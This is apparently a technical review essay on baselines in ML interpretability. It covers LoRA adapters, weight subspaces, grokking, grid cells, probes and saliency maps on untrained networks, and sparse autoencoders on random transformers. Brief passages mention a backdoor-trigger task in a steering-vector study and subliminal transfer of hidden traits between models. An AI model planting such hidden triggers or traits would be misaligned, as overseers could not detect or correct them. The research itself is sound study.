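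Wang and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a single vector that they trained directly. It did as well or better on every task except one involving a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior, where both methods generalized poorly. When they repeated the training with other seeds, the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity to one another. A single vector is enough for these tasks, but many different ones work, so it would be wrong to call any of them the model's direction for a concept. On two of the tasks, an adapter on one well-chosen layer produced out-of-context reasoning, but adapters on all layers produced almost none. The simple mechanism may therefore not describe the more common fine-tunes that adapt every layer.

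In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's unrelated outputs, such as a love of cats from lists of numbers. Changing the training method can make this effect disappear. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single vector, defined as the average shift in the student's activations. This definition always yields exactly one vector, but it did not guarantee the close alignment found with the teacher's vector. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait showed an alignment of only about 0.1. The explanation held for adapters of rank 8, 16 and 64.

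With full fine-tuning, however, none of three models acquired the trait. In a related experiment, Blank and colleagues steered the teacher directly with a vector, and full fine-tuning still transferred the vector, but more weakly. Those runs used a tenth of the learning rate and three epochs instead of ten, so rank was not the only difference. Still, a study that used only adapters could not have shown how much the effect depends on them.

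### Shared seeds that look like shared knowledge

Several methods save memory by sharing one A matrix among adapters for different tasks. They are based on the observation that A matrices trained on different tasks end up very similar, which the methods' designers attributed to shared knowledge. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, tested whether the matrices are instead similar because they started from the same random numbers.

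They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on two tasks from the Dolly-15K instruction dataset, classification and summarization. The adapters had rank 8 and modified the query matrices. Ban and Ji compared three combinations of task and seed, leaving out only the trivial case of repeating the same run:

- With different tasks and the same seed, the A matrices were highly similar.
- With the same task and different seeds, the A matrices had little in common.
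- With different tasks and different seeds, the A matrices again had little in common.

The B matrices were more alike than the A matrices whenever the seeds differed, even across tasks.

Comparing matrix entries directly would have been misleading, because many pairs of factors give the same update: BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix R. Ban and Ji therefore measured the overlap between the subspaces that the matrices span. The seed explains an overlap near one, which is far above the roughly 0.002 expected by chance here.

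A keeps its starting position because the standard initialization fills A with random numbers and sets B to zero. If g is the gradient at the layer's output, the gradient for A is (Bᵀg)xᵀ, which is zero as long as B is zero. The first training step can therefore change only B. Ban and Ji found that A stayed close to its initialization throughout training. Its small change was mostly in magnitude, while B accounted for nearly all the change in direction. They saw the same pattern in federated training, where separate clients fine-tune on their own data, and in Qwen2-7B.

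They conclude that B carries the knowledge. In a federated test with eight clients, sharing B gave an average score of 66.3 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 44.3 for sharing A. But the similarity of the B matrices does not prove shared knowledge either. Each update to B is built from the gradients g, which both tasks obtain from the same base model with the same prompt template. Training an adapter on shuffled answers would help separate the base model's contribution from the task's.

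### Do hundreds of networks share one weight subspace?

Shared starting points raise a larger question about *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that networks of one architecture converge on the same few directions in weight space, largely regardless of their data and initialization. Kaushik and colleagues analyzed more than 1,200 models, including 500 adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers (ViTs), 177 GPT-2 models and 50 fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B models. For each layer in each collection, they stacked the models' weights, subtracted a mean and found that a few directions captured most of the variance.

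To support their case beyond the spectra, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five ViTs that had not been in the collection from a 16-dimensional shared subspace. The rebuilt models reached 87.8% accuracy, against 91.3% for the originals. Mistral adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions performed far worse than those rebuilt from the leading ones. The researchers also trained ViTs on new tasks by adjusting only 10,000 coefficients within the shared subspace instead of 86 million weights. This gave 90.1% accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-100, against 92.8% for full training. The gap was larger on a set of flower images, at 90.1% against 98.8%.

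The main objection is that many of the models share an ancestor. The 500 Mistral adapters all modify one base model, and the fine-tuned LLaMA models all descend from one set of pretrained weights. Kaushik and colleagues collected the ViTs from the model-sharing site Hugging Face without filtering and describe their initializations as varied, but any that descend from the same checkpoint raise the same problem. Each fine-tuned matrix can be written as W₀ + Δ, where W₀ is the parent's matrix and Δ is a small change. In the same analysis, 500 exact copies of W₀ would share a subspace perfectly, and the spectrum would be that of W₀. Small changes will hardly alter this, and a new fine-tune of the same parent will fit the subspace too.

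Subtracting the average matrix over all the models would remove W₀. But the simplest form of the algorithm, which decomposes one side of the matrix at a time, subtracts only one average per feature, and most of W₀ remains. The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, acknowledges that its algorithm differs from its theory, in which centering removes the shared base. It presents the theory as conditional motivation, not as proof of universality.

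The reference curve in the paper represents models with independent subspaces. That is the wrong null model for 50 models derived from one LLaMA model, since nobody would expect their weights to be independent. A fairer comparison would add random changes to the original model's weights, of the same size as the real changes, and run the same analysis on the results.

Adapters do not contain W₀, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that adapter updates align little with the pretrained weights. That answers part of the objection, but Ban and Ji's result raises another. If hundreds of rank-16 adapters are trained from one seed, their A matrices will barely leave their shared starting subspace and will together span little more than 16 directions. The Mistral collection concentrated most of its information in 16 or fewer directions, so the interpretation depends heavily on whether its adapters shared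 a seed.

Networks trained from scratch offer better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues used a shared subspace to rebuild nine ResNet-50 image classifiers that had been trained independently on different datasets. The rebuilt classifiers averaged 77.9% accuracy on tasks outside the collection, compared with 81.0% for the originals. Twenty networks that each generate one 3D shape also kept their geometry. Common ancestry could explain these results only if the networks started from the same random weights. The results are still hard to interpret without a chance level, because a subspace with enough directions can rebuild any matrix. Both collections are also small and score low on the paper's own measure of suitability.

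*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) reports contrary evidence from an experiment that trained 15 small networks on the same arithmetic task from different seeds. The leading 60-dimensional weight subspaces of different networks overlapped no more than random ones did, with an average cosine of 0.466 against 0.487. Yet one network's output layer reached 95.8% accuracy on another network's hidden activations after they were rotated, against 1.0% without the rotation. These networks had learned equivalent solutions without sharing a weight subspace. The result shows that training on the same problem need not produce shared directions in the weights, though one arithmetic task does not refute the hypothesis for image classifiers.

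### Factorizing a matrix lowers its effective rank

Mehendale and Chopra were mainly studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize. Earlier work had found that the effective rank of the weights falls around that time. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix spreads over its directions. If the singular values, divided by their sum, are p₁, p₂, …, then

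effective rank = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …).

A matrix with four equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of 4, and a matrix with one dominant singular value has an effective rank near 1. To test whether low rank causes grokking, researchers can write a weight matrix as W = AB and cap its rank by limiting the inner dimension. But factorizing the matrix also changes how it trains, so Mehendale and Chopra added a control in which they factorized the matrix without limiting its rank.

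Before training, the unfactorized matrix in a small network with one hidden layer had an effective rank of 114.6. The full-rank product had an effective rank of 92.7, because multiplying two random matrices makes the singular values less even. By the end of training, the effective ranks had fallen to 104.9 and 89.1. Factorization alone also made the network grok after about 1,670 steps instead of 12,480.

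A network capped at rank 64 grokked more slowly than the factorized control. Without that control, low rank would have looked like a cause of grokking, because the capped network grokked after 2,450 steps, about five times sooner than the unfactorized network. Factorizing doesn't always speed up grokking. In a one-layer transformer, factorizing a matrix delayed it from 10,500 steps to 14,100. Mehendale and Chopra suggest that weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, is partly responsible. When applied to A and B separately, it penalizes the sum of the singular values of AB, and it was much stronger in the transformer. LoRA updates are also factorized, so an update may use fewer directions than its rank allows partly because of the parameterization.

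In the same study, the stacked query matrices of the four heads had rank 4 in every transformer, whether or not it had grokked. The architecture fixed this rank. The model's answer comes from the last position, which always holds an equals sign, so each head needs only one query vector and the gradient of its query matrix has rank one. After weight decay removes the random starting weights, one direction per head remains, which makes four in total.

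One finding held up under these controls. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the effective rank of the transformer's MLP input matrix fell by about 60% in networks that grokked, but by only 15 to 23% in networks that memorized without generalizing. The rank fell fastest about 900 steps, on average, after the networks reached 95% test accuracy, so compression is a real sign of grokking but is unlikely to cause it.

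### Grid cells and the choice of output

A dispute in neuroscience concerns the form of the answers a network is trained to give, a choice that is easier to overlook. Grid cells are neurons in rats and other mammals that fire when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice. Several groups trained networks on path integration, which is tracking position from speed and direction, and found hidden units that resembled grid cells. This suggested that brains have grid cells because they need to do path integration.

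Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, varied the architecture, the training settings and the encoding of position in the output. Most of their networks learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether grid-like units appeared depended heavily on the encoding, which can be two coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells, each most active at one location. They appeared mainly when each simulated cell had a central bump of activity surrounded by a dip, which researchers build by subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one.

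Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, explains why the dip matters. A plain Gaussian bump is strongest at frequency zero. If the narrow and wide bumps have widths σ₁ and σ₂ and equal volume, their difference has strength

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

at frequency k. This is zero at k = 0 and peaks at some intermediate frequency. A network that has to reproduce such outputs with limited resources does best to represent the strongest waves, which all have about the same wavelength. Three of these waves at 60° to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice. The widths that the researcher chose for the outputs therefore largely set the spacing of the grid.

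Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their earlier theory had already predicted which encodings would produce grid cells. They argued that the failures do not count against the theory because they came from settings where it predicts no grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that this concedes their point, because the encoding is separate from the task of path integration. They also found that the theory matched trained networks only some of the time. Both sides treat the encoding as decisive, which leaves little support for the original inference that learning to path-integrate is enough to produce grid cells.

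## Probes and saliency maps on untrained networks

Researchers can repeat their analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. If a probe can predict parts of speech from that network's activations, the result can't come from anything the network learned. Probes often succeed, because random weights preserve most of the information in the input.

### What survives random weights

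Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a random matrix R with m rows, whose entries have mean zero and variance 1/m. On average, Rx has the same squared length as x. With Gaussian entries, the squared length typically varies by a fraction √(2/m), or about 2% at m = 4,096. The same holds for the difference between two inputs, so inputs that were far apart stay far apart. This is the idea behind the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which *No Training Required* (2019) cites in a study of untrained sentence encoders. If R is square, it is almost surely invertible, and every linear probe w on x has an exact counterpart on Rx:

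w · x = (R⁻ᵀw) · (Rx).

Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, which can lose information, but a transformer's skip connections carry each token's vector past them. A probe can therefore still recover the token's identity and anything that correlates with it. The word "table" is usually a noun, so a probe that detects "table" will label most of its occurrences correctly even if the network has learned no grammar.

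Averaging the random word vectors in a text also preserves information about its words. If word v occurs c_v times among n words and has the random vector e_v, the average vector is the sum of all c_v e_v divided by n. A linear probe w turns this into the sum of c_v (w·e_v)/n, so each word v has its own weight, w·e_v. The probe therefore classifies the text by its word counts, and it can learn a negative weight for "awful" and a positive one for "superb".

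A probe can also recover a token's position from an untrained model. In GPT-style models, a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Before training, attention scores are typically close to equal, so the token at position i receives roughly the average of the first i vectors. If those vectors are independent with mean zero, the squared length of their average shrinks like 1/i, so a nonlinear probe could use it to recover the position.

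Two such layers also preserve word order. With four tokens, equal attention and no skip connections, the second layer gives the last position a weighted sum of the four original vectors, with weights of about 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. Earlier tokens get larger weights because they are included in more of the averages. "Lisa thanked Jane" and "Jane thanked Lisa" therefore produce different vectors at the last position, although they contain the same words.

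### Random encoders and control tasks

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, introduced ten probing tasks for sentence vectors, such as identifying the tense of the main verb. Some of the encoders they tested had random weights, and they described these as random projections of pre-trained word embeddings. A simple classifier given only which words a sentence contained identified the tense 77.7% of the time, against 50% by chance, even though no main verb form from the training sentences appeared in the test. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the classifier could infer it from the other verbs.

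*No Training Required* attributed most of the power of language systems at that time to good word embeddings, and used random encoders to measure the gain from training the rest of the system.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They left one LSTM at its random initial weights and trained probes on it using about 50,000 labeled sentences. The probes' accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the best trained model's on part-of-speech tagging, and within 8 points on supertagging, a harder task with 1,327 possible labels for a word's grammatical role.

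When Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on only 1% of the labeled sentences, those on the untrained network scored lower than those on any trained network, and lower than a rule that gives each word its most frequent label. They suspected that with plenty of data, the probes had been memorizing combinations of neighboring words and their labels. To check, they trained probes to predict a neighboring word from the activation at a given word. These probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one, so training had made the exact words harder to recover from the activations, though it made the grammar easier to recover.

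*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that token identity also becomes harder to recover inside current models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Linear probes trained to identify the input token at each layer had high accuracy in the earliest layers and the lowest accuracy around the middle, then improved partway in later layers. We would need to run the same probing experiment on untrained versions of these models to tell how much of this pattern comes from training.

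If probes can memorize, one remedy is to measure how well they do it. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to do this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives every distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. For part-of-speech tagging, the words in "the walk helped me" might be randomly labeled verb, adverb, noun and verb, in that order. In "they walk", "walk" is still labeled an adverb, although its real part of speech has changed from noun to verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorize which label goes with which word.

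Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes score 97% on real tags, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other 92%. Their selectivities are 27 and 5 points, and the second probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about the activations, since that probe can learn almost any labeling of words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. They also found that one layer of the language model ELMo matched a random baseline in tagging accuracy but had much higher selectivity.

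One main criticism of control tasks, made in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), is that a lookup table with no learned parameters nearly solves them. The table returns the label a word had in the training set, and the most common label for any new word. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label covers 15% of them, the table scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 96%. Control tasks are therefore much easier than tasks in which the same word can take different labels.

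*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods when a random model replaced the trained one. A model whose activations identify words more clearly can therefore get a lower selectivity score even with the same probe.

Researchers still use control tasks to test what a probe can memorize. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied them to part-of-speech tagging, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But high selectivity doesn't show that a layer computed the property, because pre-trained embeddings tend to place nouns near other nouns, which already makes real tags easier to learn than random ones. Probing an untrained network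 instead tests what the architecture and the input already provide.

### What probes read from untrained transformers

The word-counting argument implies that sentiment should be readable from an untrained transformer. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a fully randomized BERT and averaged the token vectors. A simple probe trained on these averages predicted with nontrivial accuracy whether held-out sentences came from positive reviews.

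They then compared the trained BERT with 100 randomized copies on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the randomized copies. A probe accuracy well above 50% is therefore not evidence that BERT learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it, since its advantage over the randomized copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed that advantage.

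Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the later layers measures only what those layers add. Méloux and colleagues did this with Pythia-160M, a small language model, for probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Earlier work had treated success on this task as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe on the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so they contribute to the map, but a score of 40% from a last layer would have been barely above the random baseline.

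Baselines like these affect claims about when a model learns a skill. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) followed Pythia-6.9B through its 143,000 training steps. One task was indirect object identification, with prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where the answer is Jane. A probe on the final activation classified whether the recipient was the first or the second name in the prompt. Before the model's first training step, the probe was already 92.8% accurate, compared with 50% by chance.

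The prompts came in pairs with the same words in a different order, so counting words could not have produced this score. The causal mask is a likely source, because it leaves traces of word order even in an untrained network. The probe could also have learned something about individual names. He and colleagues kept each pair of names together when they split the data, but the same name could appear in both training and test prompts as part of different pairs.

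The probe reaches 95% accuracy on this model at step 1,000, but nearly all of that accuracy was already there at step 0. A researcher who first probed the model at step 1,000 might therefore mistake it for evidence that the model had learned to track who received the ring. He et al. warn for this reason that learning cannot fully explain the early gap between the probe's readings and the model's answers.

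For a broader set of tasks, they used a simpler probe that reads a single direction. The last column gives the share of prompts for which the trained model itself ranked the right answer above the wrong one.

| Task | Probe before training | Probe after training | Model's own answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, simple | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
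| Verb agreement, subject relative clause | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Verb agreement, object relative clause | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which number is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Which number is smaller | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| True or false: x is greater than y | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

In the number tasks, a probe on the trained model could tell which of two numbers was greater every time, while the model answered correctly only 63% of the time. This gap does not by itself show that the model has knowledge it fails to express, because a probe on the untrained network scored 86%, also well above the trained model's answers. The same numbers recurred in different pairs, so the probe could have learned from its own training labels that 84, for example, is usually the larger number.

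Simple verb agreement gives much better evidence of learning. He and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether the subject of a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" was singular or plural. They tested it on nouns absent from its training prompts, so recognizing a familiar noun could not help. The probe's accuracy began near chance and was close to perfect by step 512 of the model's training, when the model's own answers were still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's words, or random numbers in place of activations, stayed near chance. The model had therefore learned to represent grammatical number in the first 0.4% of training, before its output layer could use it.

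The same study includes a baseline in its definition of learning. In an analysis of word categories, a category counts as readable only when a probe's accuracy stays at or above 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its value at step 0, for three checkpoints in a row.

### Findings that disappear without training

Some results do depend on training. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for concepts in single entries of the residual stream instead of training a probe on all entries. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, they took up to 50 example words and measured how well the sign of one entry separated those words from the rest of the vocabulary. If p is the share of example words for which the entry is positive and q is the share among all other words, the entry's score is (1 + |p − q|)/2, which ranges from 0.5 for no separation to 1 for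 perfect separation.

A concept counted as readable if its best entry scored at least 0.75. All 175 concepts met this threshold in the trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, as did 168 of the 171 testable concepts in trained Mistral 7B. In randomly initialized versions, no concepts met it in Qwen or Gemma, and 11 of 175 did in Mistral. The best score per concept averaged about 0.60 to 0.61 in the random Qwen and Gemma models. Much of the excess over 0.5 comes from picking the best of thousands of entries, since random sets of words often score above 0.6 even in trained models.

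This result is compatible with successful probes on random networks. A random matrix spreads each piece of information thinly over all the entries of a vector. A linear probe can recover it by combining thousands of entries, but a method that reads one entry at a time cannot. The single-entry result therefore shows that training aligns concepts with individual entries, not that an untrained network has lost the information. Nalagatla and colleagues used one random seed per model, so the 11 concepts in Mistral could be partly due to chance.

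Earlier in their work, they plotted every entry across all layers for twenty prompts and saw a lattice of diamonds that widened with depth. Randomly initialized language, vision and audio models produced the same lattice. Only its uneven density and a characteristic narrowing came from training.

Another common control keeps the trained network and randomizes the labels. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 while it worked on multiple-choice questions, to see how early they could read its final answer. Their probe, which combined the activations of all the tokens so far, predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, about chance. They conclude that the probe reads out information already in the activations and does not solve the questions itself.

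The control is weaker than it looks because no probe, however powerful, can learn to answer new questions from labels that are unrelated to the questions. Chance performance is therefore guaranteed in advance, unless some questions appear in both the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks avoid this problem because a word keeps its random label in the test set, so a high score can show that a probe is powerful.

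Other results in *Reasoning Theater* support the conclusion better. Without further training, the probe reached 67.77% accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions where guessing among four options would give about 25%. It also did well on the easier questions at the very start of the reasoning. A probe on an untrained network could probably read the answer late in the reasoning, where the text often states it, but would have much more trouble before the first sentence.

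### Saliency maps that ignore the trained weights

The same problem appeared earlier with image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most for a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class changes when a pixel changes slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps each time. This destroys what the classifier has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives crisp outlines of objects, barely changed when the higher layers became random.

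Saliency maps from trained and untrained networks can look alike partly because of how methods compute them. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, so every pixel with value zero gets a saliency of zero. For a white digit on a black background, only the digit's pixels can have nonzero saliency, whatever the weights are.

Guided backpropagation needs a longer explanation, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. The core of it is visible in a network with one hidden layer,

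f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + v_N max(0, w_N·x).

The gradient is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the active units, those with wᵢ·x > 0. If the weights are random, about half of the vᵢ are negative, so the terms largely cancel and the map looks like noise. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, which leaves only the active units with positive vᵢ. Their wᵢ all have a positive component along x, and the components perpendicular to x cancel on average, so the sum is close to a multiple of the image x.

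The cancellation works well only if there are many more units than input values. Convolutional networks meet this condition more easily because each unit receives input from a small patch, and a patch of 3 × 3 color pixels has only 27 values. Nie and colleagues attribute the effect to both the discarding of negative signals and these local connections, and describe the method as partial image recovery. The crisp outline comes from the input image, so it would appear even if the classifier had learned nothing.

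Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found a different mechanism in *When Explanations Lie*. Several methods start with a relevance score at the output and work back through the layers, multiplying it at each one by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose every layer uses the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). An explanation for "cat" starts at (1, 0) and one for "dog" at (0, 1). After three layers the two are almost the same, at (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). The product of many such matrices approaches rank one, so every starting point ends up on the same line. The map then barely depends on which class it is meant to explain or on the weights of the later layers. Of the eight methods that Sixt and colleagues analyzed, only DeepLIFT, which also keeps track of negative contributions, avoided the problem.

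Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task confounds the randomization test. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a trained network and a random one may respond to the same pixels, so similar maps could be correct for both. Using simple tasks they designed, they showed that some of the original results may reflect the images more than the saliency methods.

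Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections to the randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. First, maps of uninformative noise easily score well, because any change in the map improves the score. Second, when only the upper layers are randomized, the lower layers still produce the same activations. Channels with large activations will probably still influence the output strongly, so even an accurate map should partly resemble the original. Binder and colleagues also found that the test ranked methods differently from measures of how faithfully the maps reflect the model's output. These objections apply to using the test to rank methods. They don't affect the algebraic arguments about guided backpropagation and the rank-one product, because neither depends on comparing maps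 by eye.

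## Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks and with random parts

A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions in the activations that people or language models name afterwards. With an SAE, it is therefore easier to mistake structure in the text or in the SAE itself for something the network learned. Researchers have checked for this by training ordinary SAEs on random networks and by training SAEs with random parts on trained networks.

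### What an SAE optimizes and how researchers score it

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. From an activation x, the encoder computes a long vector

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),

where the function f sets most entries to zero. The entries of z are the SAE's latents. The decoder multiplies each latent zⱼ by its own decoder vector dⱼ and adds up the results:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b.

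In the standard design, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m), which penalizes both reconstruction error and heavy use of latents. A TopK SAE drops the second term and keeps only the k largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

An SAE often has 16 to 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. Researchers hope that each latent will match a concept the network uses, but the objective rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction. They therefore need other scores, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects many of them into a standard test suite. Several of these scores have baselines well above zero.

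Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the variance of the activations. A value of 0.85 means the reconstruction misses 15% of the variance.

In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they share. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent. In SAEBench, 10 of the 14 test passages are random, so for a rarely active latent, a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time.

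Sparse probing trains a probe on only the few latents, often just one, whose activations differ most between texts with and without some concept. Guessing would score 0.5, but Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.65 on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B using individual entries of the residual stream, without an SAE.

The causal editing test, RAVEL, copies selected latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen attribute and how well it preserves the others. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average near 0.5.

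### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared four versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model at step 0, before any training
- a model with all weights redrawn at random, using the mean and variance of each trained matrix
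- a model with redrawn weights that kept the trained token embeddings and output matrix

They also ran a control that they expected to fail, using the trained model but giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The word "papers" then had a different vector each time, so no latent could learn to detect it.

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents per SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score them. In the main test, Llama received passages with certain tokens marked and classified whether the marks matched the latent's activity. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while those of the noise control stayed near chance. In explained variance, too, the random versions were closer to the trained model than to the control.

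The redrawn models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing preserves the size of the weights, which training can change a great deal. Comparing the trained model with step 0 alone could therefore have made the effect of training look larger.

Varying the SAE's size and training data changed little. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only four active latents and a dictionary twice the layer's width was clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but had similar interpretability scores. These scores are a poor measure of how well an SAE describes the network, even when the network is trained.

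To find out what the scores were missing, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. If pₜ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token t in its most strongly activating passages, the token entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in this way, so their latents mostly detected one or a few tokens at every depth.

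One latent from the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B responded to the token "papers". The language model described it as referring to written documents such as academic papers, but its strongest example was about abrasive papers for sanding. A latent in layer 8 of the trained model responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. A description of a single word is easy to verify, so a latent that detects one word can score as well as a latent for a broader concept.

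The noise control had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Its latents responded to many unrelated tokens and did not match their descriptions. In the random models, latents with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, so entropy and description quality together separate trained from random networks much better than either does alone.

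### Whether the sparse structure comes from the text or the layers

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why SAEs work on random networks. One is that the input already has sparse structure and random layers preserve it, much as they preserve token identity. Suppose x = Ds + noise, where s has few nonzero entries and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

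Wx = (WD)s + W(noise).

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed, from the columns of D to the columns of WD. An SAE can be trained to recover the new directions just as it could the original ones.

The other hypothesis is that random layers create or strengthen sparse structure. Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which about five of 512 features were active at a time, and with Gaussian noise, which had no such features. Before either passed through a network, SAEs reconstructed the structured data with much sparser latents than they needed for the noise. After both had passed through a small random network, the difference was much smaller. A random network can therefore make structureless input look fairly sparse. Pre-trained word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

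The experiments do not show which effect matters more in a transformer. But preservation must explain at least part of the interpretability scores, because however sparse the layers make the activations, a description of the text can predict a latent's activity only if each token affects the activations in a consistent way.

Heap and colleagues also point out that the "papers" latent may accurately describe a simple computation that the random network performs when it carries its input forward. Even so, it would be a mistake to count the latent as evidence of learning.

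### SAEs with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network but made parts of the SAE random. They began with artificial data so they could compare the SAE's decoder vectors with the true features. Each data point was a 100-dimensional vector that combined about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions. The SAEs had the correct total number of latents and the correct number of active ones.

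When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the features could be recovered from this data. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. Explained variance was 0.71, but the same three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%.

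Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing most of the features, so explained variance is a weak test of whether it has found rare concepts.

On real language models, they compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

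- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder vector can move, but its cosine with its random start must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

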